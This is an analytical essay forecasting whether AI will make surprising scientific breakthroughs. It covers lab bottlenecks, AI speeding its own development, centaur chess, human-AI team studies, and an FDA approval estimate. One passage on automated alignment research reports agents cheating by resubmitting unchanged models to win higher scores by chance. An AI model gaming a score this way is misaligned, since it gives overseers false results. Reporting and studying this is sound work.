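Even if skill transferred completely between fields, AI would still progress faster where answers are easy to check, because easy checking helps an AI use its ability as well as acquire it. OpenAI's October release solved roughly one problem in ten. At that rate, a solver needs about ten attempts for each success. Software can make all ten at once, but a single laboratory that took a month over each attempt would need ten months. Slower progress in chemistry is therefore weak evidence that AI is worse at chemistry.

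### Experiments, materials and money

Suppose AI makes a share f of the work in a research project s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI did half the work on a project instantly, the project would finish twice as fast. Weil's fivefold speedup requires AI to eliminate 80 percent of the time, and Amodei's tenfold speedup requires it to eliminate 90 percent.

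Current gains are much smaller. *AI in Science*, a Google study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who works 45 hours a week could then do the same work in 38, or about 18 percent faster. The scientists spent most of the saved time on more research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking AI's output. A growing backlog is what one would expect if AI speeds up thinking while experiments remain slow.

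Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude and worked out scenarios for how much AI could speed up research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times*, current technology could roughly double output in computational fields, and the highest estimate for future technology is a 16-fold increase. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. Both studies come from companies that sell AI to scientists, and both found a bottleneck that their products don't remove, which makes that finding somewhat more credible.

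Optimists can reply that the formula treats the amount of laboratory work as fixed. If a laboratory can afford 100 experiments a year and five succeed, AI that raised the success rate to 25 percent would yield five times as many discoveries from the same number of experiments. Robots could also run more experiments in parallel. Amodei allowed for limits on laboratory work in his essay, and kept his estimate to a factor of ten partly because many experiments have to wait for earlier results.

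His own company identifies the same obstacle. In June, Anthropic's Zubair Jandali said Claude could now "run the work" in life sciences (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*). He also said that the research loop stalls because the experiment happens at the bench and the analysis at a keyboard. Buntz's February article adds that laboratories store their records in systems that don't connect, so someone still has to know where the samples are.

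Money limits computing as well as laboratories. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 and thinks it might slow AI progress. Codreanu and colleagues cite a concern that high costs will widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories, so a few could speed up a great deal while the average pace barely changes.

Forecasters can expect AI to improve health while doubting that it will make a move 37 breakthrough in medicine. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a LEAP survey from June and July 2026 on tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. For 2050, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would be a key factor in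 the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. Several thought AI might help more by reducing poverty.

### AI that improves AI

If AI can do the research that improves AI, every forecast date that depends on AI's ability could move earlier. In the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its own successor without human help. Clark expects AI to be able to do this by the end of 2028. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

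The best evidence for this view is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times. Anthropic says Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to NewsBricks' *Claude Now Drives 26% of Anthropic's AI Research Work* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

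The estimate behind this is less firm than it sounds. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so success may not carry over to other work.

Reported productivity has also risen much more than the pace of model improvement. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By the formula for research projects, making 52 percent of the work 12 times faster would speed up the whole by a factor of 1.9, so perhaps AI has sped up only about half the work. But employees may also overestimate their gains, and the factor of 1.9 covers a full year, for most of which they had weaker models.

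Thomas Kwa of METR approaches the same question through code, in a post that some of his colleagues disagree with. Anthropic's engineers produce about eight times as much code as before. If half their time had gone to other work, and each line of code still needed as much of that work, instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the other work isn't a strict bottleneck or that much of the new code adds little. One person who replied to Kwa favours the second explanation, saying that people can test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

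Alexander calls self-improvement one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast. Nobody has observed what happens when AI talent grows far faster than the computing power it needs for experiments, so progress could fizzle out or become extremely fast. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, takes self-improvement seriously. But in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

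AI self-improvement would shorten some waits far more than others. A discovery in biology that needs four more years of AI progress at the old pace, followed by three years of experiments, would take seven years. Doubling the pace of AI progress would cut this to five, and infinitely fast progress would still leave the three years of experiments. A problem in mathematics needs no experiments, so the wait could shrink to almost nothing. Faster AI progress would therefore widen the gap between mathematics and laboratory science at first, unless better AI also reduced the number of experiments needed.

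### Set problems and new concepts

Nearly all of AI's famous results answer questions that people had already written down. At Davos, Hassabis said that coming up with a question or hypothesis is much harder than solving an existing problem, and that current systems can't do it. This is one reason he gives AGI only a 50 percent chance by the end of the decade. Erdil gives related reasons for long timelines in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. He argues that acting independently and using common sense are harder for AI than specialised skills such as mathematics and coding, because evolution may have made these everyday abilities very complex.

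Both sides can draw on the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler noticed that the six planets then known had five gaps between their orbits, and that there are exactly five Platonic solids, shapes with identical faces, such as the cube. He proposed that one solid fits into each gap. The theory was beautiful but wrong, and he later found from another astronomer's observations that the planets move in ellipses.

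Patel's interview with Tao compares Kepler to a language model set to give more random answers. On this view, inventing a concept means making many odd guesses and keeping the few that survive testing. AI can already guess far faster than any person, so it would need only a good way to test its guesses, not a separate ability to invent. AlphaGo's search found move 37 in a similar way.

The hard part is deciding what to test and recognising a good idea. Jedlička describes BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s that searched for simple numerical laws relating two variables. People wrote all of its rules. Finding a formula that fits is a different task from realising which two quantities are worth comparing. A modern system that produces thousands of theories still needs a way to choose one. Tao said in March that AI made papers richer and broader but not deeper.

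Scientists' habits suggest that they still come up with most of their specific research questions themselves. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate when exploring a new direction, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and had the model refine or evaluate it. Scientists also reported a tilt towards safer questions in a study by Codreanu and colleagues. That fits Eamon Duede's warning, cited in the same study, that models trained on existing papers steer people towards familiar ideas.

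For now the evidence favours the sceptics, since AI-written research has contained fewer new concepts than human research in direct comparisons. But this doesn't show that invention is a separate ability. Companies have trained models mainly on problems with known answers, so a weakness at posing questions could come from that training. In 2025, AI's weakness at solving open problems looked as fundamental as its weakness at posing questions does now.

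### More results without more understanding

Some critics accept that AI will produce many more results but doubt that people will understand more as a result. Codreanu and colleagues cite Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, who warned in 2024 of "illusions of understanding", in which scientists may believe they understand something better because they have an accurate tool for predicting it. Jedlička lists opacity among the main limitations of AI systems. At the Oxford event where Clark spoke, Edward Harcourt, who directs the university's institute for ethics in AI, warned that relying on AI could weaken people's ability to think and judge.

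Scientists who use AI are much more optimistic. In a survey by Liao and colleagues, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. But the respondents had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and the reason they gave most often was finishing tasks faster. That doesn't answer the critics, because someone can finish more tasks without understanding more. Google's survey offers slightly better evidence, since the researchers it surveyed also reported more insights that cross fields.

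Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2026), recorded at the International Congress of Mathematicians, discusses why mathematicians value understanding and even storytelling. If the critics are right, many AI results will be new, correct and surprising, but experts will adopt few of them. Forecasts of solved problems would then come true well before forecasts of move 37 breakthroughs.

### What each side should expect by the end of 2028

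These expectations are judgments, chosen so that the two sides would predict visibly different things.

| Disagreement | If the optimists are right | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Success carries over from cheap checking | General-purpose models make several major discoveries in laboratory science that outside groups confirm | Mathematics and algorithms still supply nearly all major results |
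| Experiments limit the pace | Laboratories that use AI confirm discoveries several times as fast as in 2025 | The backlog of untested hypotheses grows, while confirmed discoveries barely increase |
| AI speeds up its own development | Progress accelerates again without faster growth in computing power | The pace stays near its 2026 level, or falls when computing power runs short |
| AI can invent new concepts | Specialists organise new research around a question or concept that came from AI | AI's best results still answer questions that people posed |
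| Results bring understanding | Mathematicians teach the main ideas of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to graduate students | Specialists still rely on Lean for most of the proof |

A severe shortage of computing power in 2028 could make most of the right-hand column come true even if the sceptics were wrong about what AI can do. Forecasters should therefore check how much computing power was available before counting a disappointing year as evidence for the sceptics.

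## Whether AI alone or AI with leading experts gets there first

Greg Brockman's October 2025 forecast allowed for models solving hard problems either independently or with top researchers. People disagree about which would be faster. Some think experts supply things models still lack, while others think experts will soon only slow the models down.

Dharna and colleagues, who collected the stories of AI surprising its makers, argue that such surprises turn into discoveries when people set well-scoped objectives, verify the results rigorously and apply scientific judgement. In his newsletter, Jack Clark describes researchers who want "co-improvement", in which people and AI choose problems, plan experiments and design tests together. These researchers expect co-improvement to find important paradigm shifts faster than AI that improves itself directly. Experts mainly contribute research taste,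 which *TastyBench* divides into strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) and tactical taste (choosing how to approach it).

According to *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern, by contrast, saw no chance that any combination of person and machine would stay useful for more than ten years, because people would soon be only a liability. On that schedule, mathematicians who began to get real help from models in 2025 would remain useful partners until 2035 at most. Gwern was commenting on a program that plays board games, and one reader objected that such games are a poor basis for generalising because they have limited options and no hidden information.

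### Human and computer teams in chess

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, wanted people and computers to play as partners. He wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was to reach the highest level of chess ever played. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each with a computer's help, and they drew 3–3. Players later called such teams of a person and a computer centaurs.

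From 2005 to 2008, a series of online "freestyle" tournaments let people enter with any mix of players and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won the first one, ahead of grandmasters. The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs were unusually good at getting their computers to look deeply into the right positions. An entry that used Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, won the second tournament, although Kasparov wrote that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a weak laptop.

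Shoresh (2024) writes in *Modeling the Centaur* that the teams of those years outperformed both the best people and the best machines. Their lead was probably smaller than Kasparov's account suggests. Kenneth Regan later used a stronger program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate about 850 performances by freestyle teams and as many by computers playing alone in the same years. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports that teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, but slightly less than half of the top places when ranked by the average size of their mistakes.

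The advantage faded gradually. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see much benefit from adding a person. In a freestyle tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. Whether this fits Gwern's ten years depends on which start and end dates are used. The period from León to the 2017 tournament was 19 years, while the period from the first freestyle event to Cowen's doubts was eight.

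Human experts remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes beating the Russian champion in 2017 with a new idea on move 12. Programs had overlooked the move because it seemed at first to lose a piece. It resembled move 37 on a small scale, except that a human thought of it and a computer confirmed that it worked.

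Then programs began to use neural networks. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth with 12 more wins than losses. In strong events, every game now regularly ends in a draw. These draws mean that a person's contribution rarely changes the result, but they don't prove that people contribute nothing. If both sides play almost perfectly, a slightly better team may still have no way to win.

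The human partner in centaur chess mostly decided which program to trust when programs disagreed, and a program now makes that choice too, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). Shoresh tested this idea with a simulated team of two programs, one that imitates human players and one that learned by playing itself. A network with no chess expertise learned by trial and error which program to rely on in each position, and it chose better than an expert. Combining two different kinds of player can therefore still help, even when no person manages the team.

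Chess is good evidence about tactical taste, because people lost their advantage in deciding how to pursue a fixed goal. Since chess players don't choose that goal, the game is only weak evidence about strategic taste, which is the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing.

### Experiments on human and AI teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on many other tasks. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 effect sizes, human-AI teams did on average 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

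The average hides a large difference. Where people were the stronger partner, the team beat both by 0.46. Where AI was stronger, the team did 0.54 worse than AI alone. One group of researchers had run the same experiment on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

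In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are better at noticing when the AI is wrong. People who are worse at it overrule good suggestions and accept bad ones.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because few of the experiments used the kind of generative AI that does research today. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers up to October 26, 2026. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, teams did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with an effect size of 0.35. AI agents carried out this review, and the three researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.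 Still, the review found the same pattern as the earlier results in an almost entirely different set of experiments.

Both reviews may underrate leading experts. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most of the studies gave people no chance to learn, for example by telling them whether their answers were right. Teams did somewhat better in the studies that did, though the evidence is tentative. A mathematician who has worked with a model for a year has had plenty of such feedback. The 2026 review also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, which is how most researchers use AI.

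A larger gap in the evidence is that the 2024 review covers only tasks that people and AI can each attempt alone, while some breakthroughs may need both because neither could make them alone. Direct tests of this are rare even in chess. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) found 84 recent studies that use chess to investigate strategic thinking. Only seven measured whether people and AI complemented each other, and none of those seven tested a language model.

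### Agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared the two routes in AI safety research. The experiment covered ten ways models misbehave, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

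For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, the human ideas were easy to beat because none scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

This comparison was unfair to the researchers because they couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods, so it may partly reflect luck. The researchers also averaged only 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, so few of them were leading experts in the sense Brockman probably meant.

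A second comparison avoids most of these problems, and it found no measurable benefit from expert direction on the tasks tested. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups could test and revise, and they did about equally well. Starting five agents from different human ideas didn't help either.

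People had already made the strategic choices, though, by picking the failures and the benchmarks used to score them. The agents were also less inventive than their results suggest. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach from the existing literature. Reusing a known approach is unlikely to produce a move 37, even if it is a good way to raise a score.

Many research problems have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when work is hard to supervise, agents and people can miss the same errors and become confident in a wrong result. This is a problem for AI working alone, and it also limits how much an expert can add by checking. Chen and colleagues caught cheating even with automatic scoring, in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

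### Judging which research is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models have the judgement that experts are supposed to supply. Safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the scorers were confident and one proposal was clearly ahead. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick the same winner 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

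With so few pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents but scored near chance here. Baig and colleagues still think future models could match people, partly because Fable 5 reached 69 percent on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions.

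The result favours experts less than it first appears to. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, so their taste was reliable only in clear cases. The test also measured agreement with researchers' opinions, not whether the research would have worked. A reader of *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote little and couldn't search the web.

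*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals in four fields with papers that people published in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025. The models took up the same tasks and methods as people but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI thought the AI proposals less likely to succeed, and gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared.

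Experts would probably have given move 37 a low rating too, so these ratings can't show whether unusual AI ideas are bad or merely unfamiliar. A forecaster needs to see some of the ideas tested to find out.

Expert direction can make a move 37 breakthrough less likely, because scientists evidently search close to what they and their colleagues already know. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built a model of which scientists know about which topics and used it to predict what they would discover next. Within a year, human trials had begun for more than a third of the drugs it picked as possible Covid-19 treatments, compared with 10 percent for a model that used only the content of papers.

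The same model can also look for promising ideas that scientists are unlikely to reach, which Sourati and Evans call "alien" hypotheses. An expert who steers AI towards plausible ideas may make a correct result more likely but a surprising one less likely. For instance, most specialists believed the unit distance conjecture, so many of them would have told a model to look for a proof rather than a counterexample.

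### Coming first and being better

Even if one route is better, the other may still produce the first breakthrough. "Better" compares the chance of success per attempt, while "first" also depends on how many attempts people make. Suppose each route yields successes at a steady rate:

r = attempts per year × chance of success per attempt

Call the rate r₁ for AI with experts and r₂ for AI alone. Together the two routes produce r₁ + r₂ successes a year, and the share that comes from the assisted route is

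r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

If the rates are steady and the attempts are independent, this is also the probability that the very first success is an assisted one.

Take 1,000 assisted attempts a year with a 0.1 percent chance each, and 50 unaided attempts with a 0.5 percent chance each. Then r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0.25, so the assisted route comes first with probability 1 / 1.25, or 80 percent. Yet AI alone is five times as good per attempt. Changing the inputs gives very different answers:

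| Change to the example | r₁ | r₂ | Assisted route comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 200 unaided attempts instead of 50 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 unaided attempts | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Unaided chance of 0.05% instead of 0.5% | 1 | 0.025 | 98% |
| Assisted chance of 0.5% instead of 0.1% | 5 | 0.25 | 95% |
| A new model doubles both chances | 2 | 0.5 | 80% |

A better model brings the breakthrough closer, but if it helps both routes equally, it doesn't change which one is likely to get there first (last row).

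The rates won't stay steady, because companies can add agents much faster than universities can train experts. If unaided attempts start at 50 a year and double annually, while everything else stays the same, the assisted route's chance of coming first falls from 80 to about 70 percent. It doesn't fall further because the first success will probably come before the doubling has had much effect.

The number of attempts people make depends largely on cost. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent's use of the model cost about $4 an hour. Eight hours of work therefore cost about $32 for an agent alone and $1,232 for an agent with a researcher. For the same money, people can make 38 or 39 attempts with an agent alone for every one that includes a researcher, so including the researcher is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of success by about that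 much.

If each attempt also needs $10,000 of materials and laboratory time, the costs become $10,032 for AI alone and $11,232 with an expert. The expert then only has to raise the chance of success by 12 percent (from 10 percent to 11.2 percent, for example) to justify the extra cost. The advantage therefore shifts from AI alone to AI with experts as attempts become more expensive. This is a reason to expect AI alone to get there first in mathematics and AI with experts to get there first in the laboratory, even if experts' judgement is equally good in both.

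### Who gets the credit

Forecasters also need a rule for deciding which route a result belongs to. If only the ideas and direction behind a solution count, a person can choose the problem or check the answer and the result is still AI alone. Stricter rules move many cases into the other column:

| Result | Only ideas and direction count as help | Choosing the problem also counts | Checking the answer also counts |
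|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | AI alone | AI-assisted | AI-assisted |
| Navier–Stokes problem | AI alone | AI-assisted | AI alone, since GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | AI-assisted | AI-assisted | AI-assisted |
| Minimum spanning trees | AI alone | AI-assisted | AI-assisted |
| ART enzyme system | AI alone, by Anthropic's account | AI-assisted | AI-assisted |
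| Molecule.one's new reaction | AI-assisted | AI-assisted | AI-assisted |

The last two columns each count one more kind of help than the first rule does. AI alone gets four of the six results under the first rule, none if choosing the problem also counts as help, and one if checking also counts. People who agree on all the facts could therefore still disagree about whether AI "did it alone".

If only ideas and direction count towards credit for a discovery, people and AI are judged by the same standard. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) argues for a stricter rule because people chose Navier–Stokes, redirected the agents and had already made progress on related problems. But under that rule, almost no human discovery would count as one person's work, since mathematicians also take problems from others and build on published methods.

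That rule still depends on good records. OpenAI has since said that Tristan Buckmaster's prompts from the two months before its result could not have influenced its system, which strengthens the case for AI alone, but outsiders can't check the claim. For the Riemann hypothesis, Hindustan Times notes that Levent Alpöge hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing he used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the proof would have been missing without him.

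### A forecast by field

Nobody counts all the attempts on either route, so r₁ and r₂ are hard to estimate directly. Past successes are easier to count. In mathematics and algorithms, five results clearly pass all four tests for a move 37 breakthrough: AlphaEvolve's matrix method, the unit distance disproof, the bound on the zeta zeros, the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication, and the faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. AI supplied the main ideas in all five, though people wrote the evaluator that guided AlphaEvolve.

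Laplace's rule then gives the assisted route a 14 percent chance, (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), of producing the next one. If AlphaEvolve's method counts as assisted, the chance is 2/7, or 29 percent. Companies like to publicise what their models do alone, and they often have stronger models than outside experts do, so some of the pattern reflects who has access to the strongest models rather than what experts can add.

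The table below gives judgments for the next result in each field that passes all four tests. Only ideas and direction count as help, and the judgments for mathematics and algorithms exclude results announced by December 5, 2026.

| Field | AI with experts | AI alone | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | 25% | 75% | Attempts are cheap, and a computer can check many answers |
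| Practical methods for software and AI | 60% | 40% | Scores are automatic, but agents left alone have mostly copied older methods |
| Laboratory science | 80% | 20% | Attempts are expensive, and people still work out why experiments fail |
| Medicine | 85% | 15% | People choose which drugs to test and run trials that last for years |

The 20 percent for laboratory science comes mostly from searches of existing data, like the one that found ART. Such a search takes almost no resources until somebody tests the result. The figure should rise if agents learn to recover from failed experiments without help. Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest that they can't do this yet.

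In medicine, rentosertib accounts for 10 percentage points of the 15 percent chance that AI alone gets there first. Insilico says that both the drug's target and its molecule came from AI. The 10 points assume a 40 percent chance that rentosertib is the next drug to pass the four tests, and a 25 percent chance that a judge would then credit AI alone. The judge would have to decide whether the people who took the drug into trials set the project's direction or only tested the AI's idea.

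## A worked forecast with numbers

Based on the figures available in early December 2026, there is about a 10 percent chance that the FDA will approve, by the end of 2030, an AI-discovered drug that leading specialists judge they would not have proposed. Settling the exact wording of the question and counting the drugs that could still qualify take more work than the arithmetic.

### The wording

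Dan Mayland reads a question's wording closely and checks that its base rate measures the same thing as its resolution criteria. In his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, he cites a question about driverless taxis that came with a base rate for Waymo alone, even though other companies' rides would also count.

Approval is the easy part to define, because a question on the forecasting site Manifold, *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, already has good wording for it. It requires formal approval by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on December 31, 2030. Accelerated approval counts, but emergency authorisation doesn't, and neither does a new use for an AI-designed drug already on the market. The words "in the United States" also matter, because China has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a Covid-19 drug found with AI's help, according to Global Times' *China’s first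 AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*.

A drug counts as "AI-discovered" if its company said in a paper or official filing, before approval, that AI found the target, the molecule or both. Only approvals after December 5, 2026 count, which avoids an argument about lirafugratinib.

For the surprise test, a panel of five specialists in the disease, none with a stake in the drug, say whether they would have proposed the idea on the day the company chose it. At least three must say no. They should judge the target or the kind of molecule, since nobody would have proposed the exact structure. They should also vote before the Phase III results, because people who know that a drug works tend to remember the idea as obvious.

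### At least one success

If a candidate succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n candidates succeed or fail independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The inputs below are illustrative. They describe 20 candidates in Phase II.

| Assumption added | p | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate has a 15% chance of approval, with no deadline | 15% | 96% |
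| Only 30% of the eventual successes finish by the end of 2030 | 4.5% | 60% |
| One approved drug in ten passes the surprise test | 0.45% | 9% |

A forecaster who stopped at the first row would be almost certain of something that probably won't happen.

### The same sum with current figures

IntuitionLabs reports a count presented at a 2026 cancer conference. By December 2025, 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered human trials, 60 had finished Phase I and eight had finished Phase II. That left at most 52 that had finished Phase I but not Phase II, including any that their companies had dropped. Forty is a reasonable guess for the number still in development.

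Norstella's success rates give a drug in Phase II a 14 percent chance of approval (0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92). Time is a bigger obstacle, because a drug halfway through Phase II typically needs another 6.4 years to reach approval and only four remain before the deadline. Accelerated approval saves about three years, so drugs that get it could just make the deadline. About half of the studies of AI-discovered drugs were in cancer, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, and the FDA often uses accelerated approval for cancer drugs. Even so, it seems fair to guess that only 15 percent of the drugs eventually approved will be approved in time.

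For the surprise test, the figure needed is the share of *approved* drugs that would pass, which is probably lower than the share of candidates. An analysis that IntuitionLabs cites found 67 drugs in development with AI-discovered molecules but only 24 with AI-discovered targets, and specialists might have proposed many of those targets themselves. Say 20 percent of the forty candidates would surprise the panel. Such drugs have less evidence behind them, so they probably fail more often. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, gives the example of Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS, which never got beyond an early trial. BenevolentAI's eczema drug, whose target also came from AI, missed its efficacy goals in Phase IIa. If surprising drugs succeed half as often as the others, their share of the successes is

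(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.11

or roughly one in ten.

Three drugs further along need their own estimates:

- **Zasocitinib** should get its FDA decision in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). It will probably win approval, but Sotyktu, which acts on the same target, has been on sale since 2022. AIAIAI.FYI adds that the head of research at Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".
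- **GB-0895** is Generate Biomedicines' antibody for severe asthma, given every six months. The company says it optimised the antibody with AI. Results from two Phase III trials of 786 people each should come in late 2028 or early 2029, which leaves just enough time for approval. An existing asthma drug already blocks the same protein, so the panel is unlikely to be surprised.
- **Rentosertib** would probably pass the surprise test, but its last main measurement is due only in October 2029, and the FDA would have to accept a trial run entirely in China. Safety is another worry. In Phase IIa, only 67 percent of patients in the high-dose group completed treatment, compared with 88 percent on placebo.

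| Candidate | US approval by the end of 2030 | Passes as AI-discovered and surprising, if approved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| GB-0895 | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Rentosertib | 2% | 65% | 1.3% |
| Each of 40 drugs in Phase II | 2.1% | 10% | 0.21% |

When the probabilities differ, the chance that all candidates fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. The result is

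1 − 0.9905 × 0.992 × 0.987 × 0.9979⁴⁰ = 0.11

The surprise test makes a large difference. Without it, the chance of at least one AI-discovered approval is about 99 percent if zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered, and 58 percent if neither zasocitinib nor GB-0895 does.

Most of the 11 percent comes from the forty drugs in Phase II, so the guesses about them deserve the most attention. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) quotes FDA success rates of about 33 percent for Phase II and 25 to 30 percent for Phase III. At those rates, a drug has about a 9 percent chance of passing both phases, compared with 15 percent at Norstella's rates. The 45 percent success rate that AI-native companies recently reached in Phase II would raise that chance.

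| One change to the inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| The FDA's success rates for Phases II and III | 8% |
| 45% succeed in Phase II instead of 28% | 15% |
| All 52 drugs are still alive | 13% |
| 30% of successes finish in time instead of 15% | 18% |
| 20% of approved drugs from this group pass the surprise test instead of 10% | 18% |

### When candidates succeed or fail together

The formula assumes that candidates succeed or fail independently, but drugs share owners, targets and regulators. In May 2025, the AI drug company Recursion dropped three clinical programmes at once to streamline its pipeline. One had shown an encouraging Phase II result, with smaller lesions in 50 percent of patients on the high dose and 28 percent on placebo.

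Take the 20 illustrative candidates at 4.5 percent each. Suppose there is an even chance of a good climate, in which each has an 8 percent chance, and a bad one, in which each has 1 percent. The average is still 4.5 percent, but the chance of at least one success is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.92²⁰) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) = 0.50

instead of 60 percent. The expected number of successes hasn't changed. They are just more likely to come in a bunch, which leaves more cases with none. If all 20 always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 4.5 percent.

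Links matter much less when success is rare, because two successes would be very unlikely even without them. If each of the forty Phase II drugs has a 0.4 percent chance of success in a good climate and 0.02 percent in a bad one, the overall forecast falls only from 10.8 to 10.6 percent.

The panel also links the candidates' outcomes, because how strict the specialists are affects every candidate's chance of passing. A forecaster who knows how a panel is likely to vote should therefore change the surprise figure for all the drugs together.

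### Candidates that enter later

Companies will start testing many more AI-discovered drugs before 2030, but few can finish in time. Sixty new drugs, each with a 6.7 percent chance of eventual approval, would produce about four approvals on average. If one approval in a hundred came in time and one in ten of those drugs passed the surprise test, the sixty would add only 0.4 percentage points to the forecast. With a deadline of 2040, nearly all the approvals could come in time, and the same sixty drugs would by themselves give a 33 percent chance that at least one passes the test.

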